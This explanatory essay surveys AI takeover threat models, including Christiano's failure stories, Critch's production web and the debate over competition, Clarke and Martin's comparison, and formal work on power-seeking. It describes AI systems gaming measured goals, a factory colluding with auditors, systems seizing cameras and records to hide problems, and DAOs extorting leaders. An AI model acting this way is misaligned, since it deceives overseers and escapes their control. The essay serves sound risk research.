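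The link between growth and the spread of AI follows from arithmetic. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI can do any human work, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | World output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
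| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

World output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. It also roughly doubles over the previous four years, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling. So AI already produces as much as all of humanity when the one-year doubling begins. If AI output instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling would come as AI went from an eighth of human output to one and a quarter times human output. World output would have risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, and Christiano would call that takeoff fast.

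In a slow takeoff, AI systems already have customers, budgets and permission to act by the time any of them is powerful enough to take control. A system whose interests then diverge from those of humans doesn't need to steal money to pay for its first server. This assumes that control is lost late in the process. The test for slow takeoff measures only economic output, so an AI could in principle seize power while its share of the economy was still tiny. Christiano's reason for expecting slow takeoff makes that less likely, because it implies that weaker, profitable systems come first.

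Alexander argued in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that the slower people expect takeoff to be, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how control might be lost in such a world. Christiano rejects what he calls the stereotyped image of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. The essay assumes fairly broad use of AI, which he acknowledges becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. Its two parts describe humanity going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

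Part I is about measurement. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count the votes, but it cannot learn this way how to help Bob judge whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, so those goals increasingly determine what happens.

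Companies are measured by profit, which they at first raise mostly by making things people want. Eventually, Christiano wrote, the pursuit of profit mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, and "extortion and theft". This story of lawful competition therefore ends partly in crime. He gave no example of a theft, but a system that tries everything and repeats whatever raises measured profit will eventually try stealing, and will continue if nobody notices or stops it. By then the police have the same problem, and reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens.

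Investors in Part I still "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies. When they try to use the money to change something, advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. This is a serious problem for Murphy's argument, because the investors keep legal ownership of their shares but can't use the wealth to get what they want.

People correct such abuses for a while by improving the measures and adding rules. Later the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people have to leave those to trial and error as well. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People get richer for a time, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano told a fuller version of this failure in 2021.

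Part II concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has reason to perform well because its developers will then deploy it. Testing for good behaviour may only teach such a system to appear well behaved. Early on, these systems gain influence by being useful, and they may provide services "to make money for them and their owners". Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and disappears.

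Eventually society depends on these systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. From then on they have less reason to cooperate. Christiano thought the breakdown would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more. It could also come quietly, if military leaders gave an order and nobody carried it out. He added that influence-seeking systems might achieve a similar bloodless revolution legally, so even Part II does not always require a crime.

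Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented that Part II closely follows Bostrom's plot, in which an AI prepares in secret and then turns on its creators. For the economic route, the main difference is that Bostrom's AI has to raise money after it escapes, while Christiano's systems are already earning it in jobs that people gave them.

### Would successful systems rebel?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the most successful AI systems would want a catastrophe, since they would have the most to lose and so ought to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could do enormous damage if they all launched coups at once but have no good way to coordinate this. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that little coordination might be necessary, because many military commanders in early twentieth-century China had become warlords at around the same time. He thought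 that today's leaders refrain mostly because a coup would not get them more of what they want. AI systems might choose differently if they expected humans to take back power, or if they could seize a great deal of human property in the confusion.

This is Shulman's 2010 comparison between cooperation and aggression, except that here a system's chance of winning also depends on what the other systems do. Ngo thought a successful revolt would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He was unsure whether AI systems would reach that point.

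Wei Dai also suggested a lawful way for a multipolar economy to become unipolar. AI-run companies could merge more easily than human ones, because the systems could adopt the same goals and avoid the usual coordination costs. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others might let one AI run their whole economy to gain an advantage over rivals. That AI could eventually become strong enough to turn on humanity. Christiano regarded this as one of many ways the details could differ and the risk could increase.

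### The later seizure by force

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Shulman objected mainly that its wording misled readers. Its talk of losing influence suggested that nobody would seize anything by force. He argued that if AI systems with bad goals keep gaining power, they will end up controlling or building the world's military forces, and can then take everything from humans. As an example of the confusion, he cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that could lead readers to conclude that humanity would merely become irrelevant.

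Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken and that he had not communicated the end state well. He wrote that robot armies were an important part of Part II, although failure would probably come before machines could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. He defended Part I's emphasis on the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster, which would be long over by the time robot armies were killing everyone. He also thought that developers would probably manage to build systems that avoid killing people for some time, so a story that began with killing would make the problem look easier than it is.

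Christiano conceded that the period might be short. He wrote that if machines surround the sun with solar collectors in 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. In this exchange he put the robot takeover perhaps a year or so after the events of Part I. Part I therefore lacks open force partly because Christiano ended the story before the takeover.

Shulman doubted that even this intermediate stage would be stable. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who could no longer do that would soon lose nearly everything else. He could imagine one mixed outcome, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control.

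## 2021: The production web and the dispute over whether competition is enough

Christiano's 2019 essay still relied partly on influence-seeking AI systems. Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street and researcher at MIRI, wanted to show that humanity could die out without them. On 31 March 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI technology leads to extinction and no single person, company or machine is the cause. Four of the stories are versions of the production web.

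### From office software to dry wells

Version 1a begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and settle quarrels. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Firms that prefer human managers take longer to close deals and lose business to competitors that use the software.

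The most automated firms then begin trading with one another. In Critch's story, they include materials, real estate, construction and utilities companies, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers. Together these firms can meet all their own needs. The arrangement resembles Scott Alexander's loop of steel and mining robots, but with more industries, and Critch lists the "ascended economy" among his forerunners. One firm develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of the firms, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

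The firms switch to digital currencies because waiting for banks run by humans wastes time. They lose the paper trail as a side effect, not in order to frustrate auditors.

Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts don't help while consumers keep getting cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms' facilities are everywhere and well defended. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines don't.

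That ending depends on the companies being "well defended". A company that keeps out officials with a valid court order is breaking the law, even if it acted lawfully until then. Destroying the air supply would also break many existing laws, so by then legislators must have changed those laws or the authorities must have stopped enforcing them. Version 1a is vague about this.

### Why the order of events doesn't matter

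In version 1b, engineers are automated before managers. The original product is a coding assistant, which some firms use to build negotiating software, and the tool that replaces managers comes later. In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating themselves. Regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend, why they spend it and how society will benefit. Countries that demand less attract the firms, and stricter ones loosen their rules to compete. When citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, the governments find they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

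All three versions end in extinction. Critch infers that it makes little difference which job is automated first or which institution falls behind, so long as competition keeps rewarding faster production. He calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, and explains it with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant.

The walk is robust because a distraction doesn't stop it. If somebody wanders off to look in a shop window, the others continue and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because the walkers can trade roles along the way. Whoever is in front tends to choose the path, and the people behind follow. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going. Similarly, correcting or closing one AI company may achieve little if a competitor takes over its role.

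A robust process usually has a control loop, a mechanism that detects deviations and corrects them, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, competition is the control loop. A firm that pauses to consult its human staff loses orders to a faster firm, so production as a whole doesn't slow down. Competition eliminates the slower means of production, including humans. Critch doesn't think every such process is harmful. He supports a proposal for companies to compete at regulating AI, which would use the same mechanism to protect people.

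He offers two explanations of the extinction and regards both as correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. The first is that many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part, so one remedy would be to give every agent a strong preference against human extinction. The second is that competitive pressure caused it, so another remedy would be to reduce that pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with one another.

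Critch wrote all three versions, so their shared ending doesn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. They make it plausible that the order of automation is unimportant if competitive pressure is strong and constant, but none of them shows what would happen if the pressure were weaker. One reader, who admired the post and assigned it to everyone he mentored, doubted that the pressure would be so strong and constant. He pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can rebel.

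### A fast version that begins with contracts

The production web story normally unfolds over years, but version 1d takes little more than one year, which makes it a useful test of whether speed drives AI systems to crime. A fictional company called CoinMart invents a currency, GasCoin, and wants people to use it. On day 1 it releases free bargaining software, which developers use to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that hold money and make deals under rules written in code. The DAOs look for companies that could profit from working together, introduce them by email and take a cut. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

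| Time | What the DAOs do | Plainly lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 90 | Broker deals for a commission and acquire computing power from human companies | Yes |
| Around day 90 | Predict how institutions and the stock market will behave, and infer private information | Depends on how they get and use the information |
| Days 90 to 180 | Run anonymous news sites that leak true information, making companies readier to deal with DAOs | Doubtful |
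| Months 6 to 12 | Buy real estate companies, build free homes, and give homeowners cars and yachts so they won't press for regulation | Mostly, unless the gifts go to officials |
| Start of year 2 | Send lethal drones to visit some leaders of nuclear powers during disarmament talks | No |

Critch doesn't comment on the legality of any step, so the verdicts in the last column are not his. The conduct stops being plainly lawful around day 90. Working out a company's secrets from public sources is ordinary investment research, but trading on a tip from an insider is a crime in many countries, and it's unclear from the story which the DAOs do. The leaks are worse. Their truth would defeat most libel claims, but the publisher hides its identity and its interest in the result, and may be disclosing trade secrets or manipulating a market. Sending an armed drone to make a president agree to something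 is extortion under any reasonable definition.

By the time the drones appear, the DAOs already do business with almost every major company. They have hired roughly 100,000 carpenters, nearly a tenth of the world's total, and by the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. They want a world without nuclear weapons, presumably because such weapons are among the few things that could still stop them, and they don't need the leaders' money. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI may commit a crime early on to pay for its first equipment, whereas the DAOs start with honest business and eventually use the profits to pay for the means of coercion.

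Speed alone doesn't lead the DAOs to steal in this story, and the reason seems to be their starting position. CoinMart's software gives every DAO a currency, permission to trade and willing customers. No DAO expects its developers to shut it down next month, so none has to hurry. Governments worry, but they respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing good.

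Having many systems doesn't keep them honest either. When one DAO's leaks bring it more business, the others notice and start their own anonymous news sites. Competition spreads whatever is profitable, so a dubious practice will spread as readily as a good product if nobody punishes the first to try it.

In the second year, three of the DAOs begin covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out. Even if each lasted only one day, a single factory would lead to almost ten million after ten days. To avoid a war, the three DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. Competition authorities normally treat an agreement among rivals to divide territory as a serious offence, but by then no authority could stop it. The story ends like the others, with humans running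 out of land, water and air.

### What happens to the shareholders' money?

Critch and Christiano argued at length in the discussion under Critch's post. Christiano agreed that competition would make firms automate, trade and reinvest as efficiently as possible, but objected that a firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would do all of this too. It could run the same factories, negotiate just as quickly and join the same network of trades. The shareholders would then decide how to use the proceeds. If they were running out of drinking water, they would tell the firm to get them some, and it would work at this as hard as it had at making steel.

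Christiano asked at what point the firm stops serving its owners, and why. He also asked why an AI chief executive that was on the board's side wouldn't tell the directors what was going wrong. Critch's story has the firms "maximizing production", but no shareholder wants production for its own sake. Christiano thought the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that competition alone didn't explain the disaster. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had the same reaction.

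A possible answer is that firms which spend nothing on humans grow faster and eventually own everything. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He estimated that if the average saving rate were 99 per cent and his own were 95 per cent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. On a simple model, in which wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is smaller still. His wealth would multiply by

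10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900,

which leaves him with 69 per cent of his original share. Even a person who spent half her income would become about 100 times richer, although her share would fall to about 1 per cent of what it was.

The argument could fail if the things people need become much more expensive. If the price of land and fresh water rises as fast as the economy grows, a person who is 100 times richer can buy only a hundredth as much of them as before. Christiano considered whether keeping the Earth habitable might become very expensive relative to world output, but he had not seen a plausible version of this scenario. He also noted that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than differences in saving move the other way, and he thought war was a greater danger than those differences.

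Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A system that is 99.99 per cent aligned looks safe, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He then described how a board might choose to give up control. At first the AI chief executive meets the directors regularly, and they correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to skip them. It warns the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to proceed anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but a board that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. Critch called this a bargaining failure, and mentioned antitrust law as one reason companies might struggle to agree on something better.

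Christiano was not persuaded that such a system should be called aligned. He argued that a system that keeps the directors satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they want, or that takes their property and won't return it when asked, is exactly what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining different check-ins. If a small team could do a check-in in a couple of days, the system is nearly aligned and the board is being reckless, but if it takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the technology is mainly at fault.

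Critch's next attempt used two rival cultures, A and B, which both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture forms that cares only about efficiency. It makes A more productive, B feels threatened and lets a similar subculture develop, and the two subcultures cooperate better than A and B did. Christiano asked for a concrete case. Suppose the United States and China both have industries that make widgets. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would earn less than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the generous firm. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. He said he would try to turn the main confusions into a new post, and the exchange ended without agreement.

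Christiano is right on the narrow question of whether competition is enough. Competition explains why the firms automate and trade with each other, but an obedient firm with a trillion dollars could still buy water for its owners. Something else has to explain why the owners lose control of their money. Critch's story about the boards is a good candidate, because it explains why sensible people would knowingly give up the power to correct their own company. Shulman sided with Christiano but accepted a version of this. He thought competitive pressure was the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

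Two further points in the discussion make "aligned with shareholders" less reassuring. One commenter observed that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live, so raising the share price may not serve the shareholders. Katja Grace, whom Critch cites in the post, gives an example in which a man named Bob gets a thriving business and his AI gets the future, a deal that satisfies Bob but leaves everyone else worse off.

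Shulman doubted that the powerful would let things go so far. In 2021 the United States had an annual output of more than $20 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy he put at over $130 trillion. He argued that if AI advisers honestly warned their leaders that they and everyone else were about to die, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Critch was more pessimistic, giving at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually surrender control of their technology until humans died out, and at most about 3 per cent to a takeover by a single power.

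By 2024 Critch had a different explanation for why the owners don't object. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), the AI systems may be perfectly obedient, but some of the people they obey don't mind if humanity ends. He calls this attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as humanity's successors. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate an economy that no longer needs humans, and to gain power from it until they die too. He estimates that 1 to 10 per cent of AI developers think this way, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

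This removes the need for disobedient machines. It also keeps the story lawful for longer, since a shareholder may legally spend her dividends on more robots instead of farms. But it doesn't explain how a small minority comes to outweigh the rest. By Christiano's arithmetic, owners who wanted to live could keep most of their share by saving nearly as much as the successionists did. Critch's story requires the minority to start out rich or gain an advantage that saving alone wouldn't give it.

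His probabilities had also risen steeply. He now gave a 35 per cent chance that humanity would die out because it lost control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability, and a further 50 per cent chance that it would die out gradually through industry. To prevent gradual extinction, he wants to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that somebody always has a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. He founded a health technology business partly for this reason.

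### The factory that colluded with its auditors

On 7 April 2021, a week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier. "Outer" means that the fault lies in what developers reward. Training teaches the story's AI systems to produce results that humans will judge to be good, which are not always good results.

The setting resembles the production web. Machine learning systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, design new robots, and decide which companies to invest in. Investors fear missing the boom, and the American defence establishment fears falling a few years behind China. People soon lose the ability to judge a factory design or an investment on its merits. Christiano gives one reason in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about a similar world. Someone who deploys an AI system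 today often has to understand the job quite well, but AI may take over deployment too.

People therefore judge the systems by results, and some of the systems cheat. An automated financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to report excellent quarterly revenue that doesn't exist. Both frauds are committed by businesses that have customers and operate in the legal economy.

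The factory cheats because its score depends on the report, and neither system is gathering resources for a takeover. Christiano told Critch that the factory could predict its customers would be angry when they found out months later, but cheated anyway. He used the case to argue that each machine in his story is itself misaligned, rather than well-meaning but unable to reach an agreement with the others.

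At first developers use a simple cure, a heavy penalty whenever somebody uncovers a fraud, even long afterwards, and the systems learn to avoid frauds that will come to light. People audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices and read their email. At one stage criminals could use untraceable drones to steal, kidnap and extort, so cities need automated defences until new rules make each attack traceable to someone. The rules work, although hardly anyone understands them. People are healthier and better educated, and many live in beautiful new homes.

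All these measures train the systems to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. While humans can still investigate, the easiest way to prevent reports is to behave well. Eventually machines build the cameras, run the communications and write the forecasts. They break into the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with images of perfect news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. The story ends with unauthorised computer use on an enormous scale, but the machines do it to control what the records show, long after they have stopped needing money.

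One participant in the debate took Christiano's story as a warning about Critch's preferred remedy. Better institutions and constant supervision might have saved people in the production web. The society in Christiano's story tries both and succeeds for a while, but fails once humans can no longer understand the supervision itself.

Christiano did not present this story as his forecast. He had made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and he placed the story perhaps between the 10th and 20th percentile on each count. He doubted that real governments would be so well organised. He thought another family of stories was likely, in which civilisation breaks down much earlier, while people shout at one another and AI systems commit fraud and steal "all over the place", but he left those for another time.

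## 2021 to 2024: Which assumptions separate the two kinds of story

By 2021 there were so many takeover stories that readers had trouble telling them apart. Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, two AI risk researchers, published two essays that year comparing seven of the best known. They defined a takeover as any outcome in which AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future. This definition doesn't require violence or lawbreaking, so it covers takeovers by automated businesses as well as by an escaped superintelligence.

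Most of the seven stories came from Bostrom, Christiano and Critch. Kokotajlo contributed one in which AI systems already work throughout the economy. One system buys more computing hardware than the others, puts more effort into improving itself, and pulls ahead until it can defeat everybody.

Clarke and Martin first sorted the stories by speed, the number of systems that take over, and the type of misalignment. Besides the "outer" kind in Christiano's factory story, they considered "inner" misalignment, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The second essay added competitive pressure and the capabilities an AI would need for a takeover.

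| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Competitive pressure | Capability needed for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain in a box" (Bostrom's main scenario) | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Matters little after release | Extreme, because the AI starts with almost nothing |
| "Flash economy" (Critch's version 1d) | Fast | Several | Outer | Strong | High, but only after the AI has built its own facilities |
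| Christiano's Part I (2019) | Slow | Many | Outer | Quite strong | None, because people hand over control |
| Christiano's factory story (2021) | Slow | Many | Outer | Somewhat strong | Enough to seize cameras and records, with factories already in hand |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer, with cruder goals | Very strong | Somewhat less, because appearances no longer matter |
| Christiano's Part II (2019) | Slow | Many | Inner | Strong | Less again, because the AI strikes during a crisis |
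| Kokotajlo's story | Slow | One | Outer or inner | A race for economic or military dominance | Very high, because it must also beat rival AI systems |

Some of these entries are debatable. In their first essay, Clarke and Martin argued that pressure must be stronger in Christiano's factory story than in his Part I, because people keep using AI after visible frauds. In their second, they argued that the pressure must be weaker, because a society under severe pressure would not stop to make so many repairs. Both arguments are sensible, and Christiano's text doesn't settle the matter.

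Clarke had also helped survey leading researchers in AI safety and governance. Respondents assumed, for the survey, that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among possible causes. On average, they gave 16 per cent to a superintelligence of Bostrom's kind, 18 per cent to Christiano's Part I, 16 per cent to his Part II, 26 per cent to war and misuse together, and the rest to other causes. The researchers evidently did not regard sudden takeover as the standard case.

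### Seizing power or receiving it

The main finding helps explain how the AI systems in these stories get their money and whether they obey the law, although neither essay sorts the stories by those features. Someone writing a fast story has to explain how a system that starts with almost nothing could defeat everyone else, while someone writing a slow one has to explain why people keep deploying dangerous AI for years.

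In a brain-in-a-box story, the important mistakes come early, when developers build the system and perhaps release it. After that, nobody has time to respond, so it makes little difference how careful the rest of the world is. In a slow story, people have time to notice failures and act on them. Clarke and Martin argued that slow stories therefore need competitive pressure to explain why people don't respond well enough. The weaker the pressure and the wiser the decisions, the more capable the AI has to be for the story to end in disaster.

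The skills an AI needs also depend on where it starts. A system with no property must gain control of things that belong to others, so Clarke and Martin expected fast stories to rely on persuasion and cyberattacks. A system that already runs factories might only need robots or drones to defend them. The need for hacking explains much of the crime in takeover stories, because an author who makes an AI good enough at hacking to seize infrastructure has also made it good enough to steal money. Persuasion has less to do with crime, since an AI can also use it lawfully on customers and investors.

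Clarke and Martin describe two conflicting intuitions about how much a system could achieve from a weak start. The economic one, which Christiano shares, is that a project needs a substantial fraction of the world's resources before it can dominate the world. The historical one is that some people have done enormous damage starting from almost nothing. Adolf Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's wealth in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later. But his example supports the slow stories at least as well as the fast ones, because his attempt to seize power by force in 1923 ended in prison, and he became chancellor ten years later when the German president appointed him.

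The weakest assumption in the slow stories is that people would keep giving power to AI after several alarming accidents. Clarke and Martin compared two precedents. Governments have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, partly because they know how terrible and immediate the results would be. But people kept burning fossil fuels after scientists had plausible evidence of climate change, because the profits came before the harm and much of the harm fell on others. Which precedent fits AI better depends on the delay between profit and harm and how much of the harm falls on the people making the decisions.

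Anyone writing a slow story has a reason to keep the early business lawful. A few large thefts by AI systems would serve as a warning, while a company that lawfully sells good products gives hardly anyone a reason to switch off its software. Clarke and Martin made the more general point that in slow stories people give AI systems power before the systems seize any, so the systems cannot look too dangerous at first.

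They also considered how well people can correct AI systems with quick repairs as problems appear. If such repairs always worked, there would be no catastrophe, and if they never worked, a series of accidents would probably frighten people into stopping. Slow stories therefore assume that repairs work on weaker systems, which encourages people to deploy more of them, but fail once the systems are powerful. In fast stories this assumption hardly matters, because there is no time for repairs.

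### A production web that fails

Clarke and Martin also wrote new stories by changing some of these assumptions. In one, "Failed Production Web", companies adopt AI as they do in Critch's story, and each system fills its own place in the market. But the systems misjudge one another, or have picked up unintended goals, and they constantly look for ways to exploit and defraud one another. Eventually they fight with physical weapons, and the war kills humans as a side effect.

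The story is only a few sentences long, but it shows that many competing AI companies need not compete lawfully. It has the same slow pace, large number of systems and strong position in the economy as the original production web, yet its firms turn to fraud. The original web works only if firms can rely on one another's contracts, or at least on somebody to enforce them.

Clarke and Martin don't explain why the cheating continues. A firm that cheats every supplier should soon have no suppliers, and its victims have good reason to warn others about it. The fraud could continue if firms can easily change their identities, if the courts work too slowly to matter, or if each firm expects to be cheated and sees no point in being honest first.

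### Does anyone have to plan it?

According to Clarke and Martin, highly agentic systems appear in all seven stories, including Christiano's Part I, in which nobody stages a coup. They thought a takeover by non-agentic AI was implausible because such systems are by definition worse than humans at making plans.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, had taken a different view of Scott Alexander's ascended economy. They called it a "distributed (and non-agential) superintelligence" created by market forces, and thought it might have no purpose and could gradually push humans out of existence.

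Their own table complicates this because it lists the ascended economy under interactions among many agents, rather than under risks that involve no agency, such as software that only answers questions. They compared such interactions to arms races and the overuse of common land, in which each participant acts sensibly but the group does badly. The reasonable reading is that the companies are agents but the economy is not. A company that makes mining robots plans its purchases and deliveries, but no one plans to displace humans.

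On that reading, the two pairs of authors disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different levels and different parts of the story. Wealth can move from people to automated companies without any plan for the whole economy, because each sale makes sense to the buyer and the seller. Resisting a government that tries to take the wealth back is harder without a plan, since somebody has to foresee the attempt, prepare defences and coordinate them across many sites. Clarke and Martin described the production web as systems with narrow goals that join together and acquire larger goals along the way. If the systems never acquired larger goals, Clarke and Martin expected disorganised breakdowns, or systems that tampered with their own reward signals without trying to seize resources.

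Low agency doesn't guarantee lawful conduct either. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined ransomware, software that extorts money from computer users, with its own holdings of digital currency, which it uses to pay people to spread and improve the software. It would need far less than human intelligence. They compared it to capitalism, which might also pay humans to exclude humans, although competition laws and welfare states limit this. Their ransomware is close to an illicit version of the ascended economy, since it grows by paying willing helpers with money extorted from others.

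### Smaller advantages

Most takeover stories end with an AI that can dominate the world. Sotala (2016) argued in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI could reach that position by several routes, and that critics were wrong to treat the danger as a single chain of necessary events. An AI could gain a decisive advantage suddenly, through a surplus of cheap hardware, faster thinking or rapid self-improvement, or gradually, as companies replaced workers with cheaper machines. The routes could also combine if an AI that had become powerful by acquiring responsibilities over several years then found a way to become much more capable suddenly.

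In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) added the idea of a major strategic advantage, a lead large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe but not necessarily large enough to rule afterwards. An AI might have this advantage without being superintelligent if it were good enough at one dangerous thing. The AI might also have limited aims, such as getting free of its developers and protecting itself from stronger AI systems.

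Sotala gives the full argument in a book chapter. Its Polish translation, *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (Sotala, 2024), applies Shulman's comparison between cooperation and aggression to such AI systems. A system with only a major advantage might use extortion, or threats of limited harm, to gain resources. This becomes more attractive if nobody can trace the threats to the system, allies protect it, or stronger AI systems are already causing so much trouble that it seems too minor to punish.

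The chapter lists factors that make an attack more or less likely, and a good position in society can do either. An AI that controls a powerful organisation has some protection, because others cannot attack the organisation without greatly harming bystanders. But the AI may also lose the organisation if the AI misbehaves. Both points apply to an AI that starts out in business.

Sotala also pointed out that an AI that depends on the human economy for electricity and spare parts endangers itself if it damages that economy. The more selective its attacks, the less this danger restrains it. Theft is an unusually safe form of aggression in this respect, since the AI can take money from one victim and leave the power stations running.

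Security against intruders does not stop an AI that acts lawfully. Good computer security would make it harder for an AI to break into automated factories and use them to build better hardware. But as Sotala noted, it would not help if the AI already managed the factories or had enough money to buy their services on the open market.

The chapter includes a route to dominance through trade alone. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had argued that an AI should concentrate on what it does best and buy everything else, because the rest of the economy is improving too. AI systems that think faster than people would gain more from trading with one another than with humans, so their part of the economy would grow fastest. In Hall's example, it grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months. The AI community as a whole has a decisive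 advantage even though no single system does.

### When taking beats trading

These arguments leave open when an AI that could trade for resources would prefer to take them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to answer this with a mathematical model of a universe divided into regions. An agent can spend resources in a region to change it or to extract more resources, and it chooses the plan whose final result it values most.

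Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and extraction there returns at least as many resources as it uses while supplying something that allows a better result elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan then includes extraction from that region. An agent that cares a little about the region will still extract from it if the gain elsewhere outweighs the loss there.

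In the simplest example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to get one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it destroys nearly every digit in the human region. If it cares about that region, it destroys the 0s or turns them into 1s, so in both cases it rearranges the region to suit its own goals.

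Several writers had suggested that powerful machines would cooperate with humans because trade is useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agreed, provided the machine gains more by trading than by taking. They thought it was reasonable to assume this only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also rejected the argument that a machine would leave Earth alone because space contains more energy. It could use both, as long as Earth's resources were worth the effort of extracting them.

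Nobody owns anything in the model's universe, so digging up unclaimed ore and emptying a bank account would be the same kind of action. Ownership could matter only by making one of them require more resources. The result explains why a very strong agent might ignore property law, but we can't use it to work out how strong the agent has to be, because that depends on police, courts and other defences that the model leaves out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that real systems cannot search every possible plan, and that the model has no good way to represent rivals of similar power. Their agent treats a rival as part of its environment and must be able to predict what the rival will do.

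Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticises a range of such theorems, including this one. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, built another formal model and concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may not be much help in predicting what AI systems will do.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related point about the assumptions behind the classic arguments in a 2024 essay. An AI that chooses rationally will attempt a takeover only if it prefers its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith divided that choice into five considerations:

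- how satisfied the AI would be with the peaceful alternative
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how strongly it objects to the things it would have to do on the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it would dislike having tried and failed.

Carlsmith thought that the classic arguments, in Bostrom's book and much of Yudkowsky's writing, depend heavily on takeover being very easy, almost certain to succeed and possible in many different ways. If takeover is like that, most of the list doesn't matter. The AI needs only a slight preference for ruling the world. If it objects to lying, it can find a plan that involves nothing it counts as lying. It hardly needs to consider failure, which is very unlikely.

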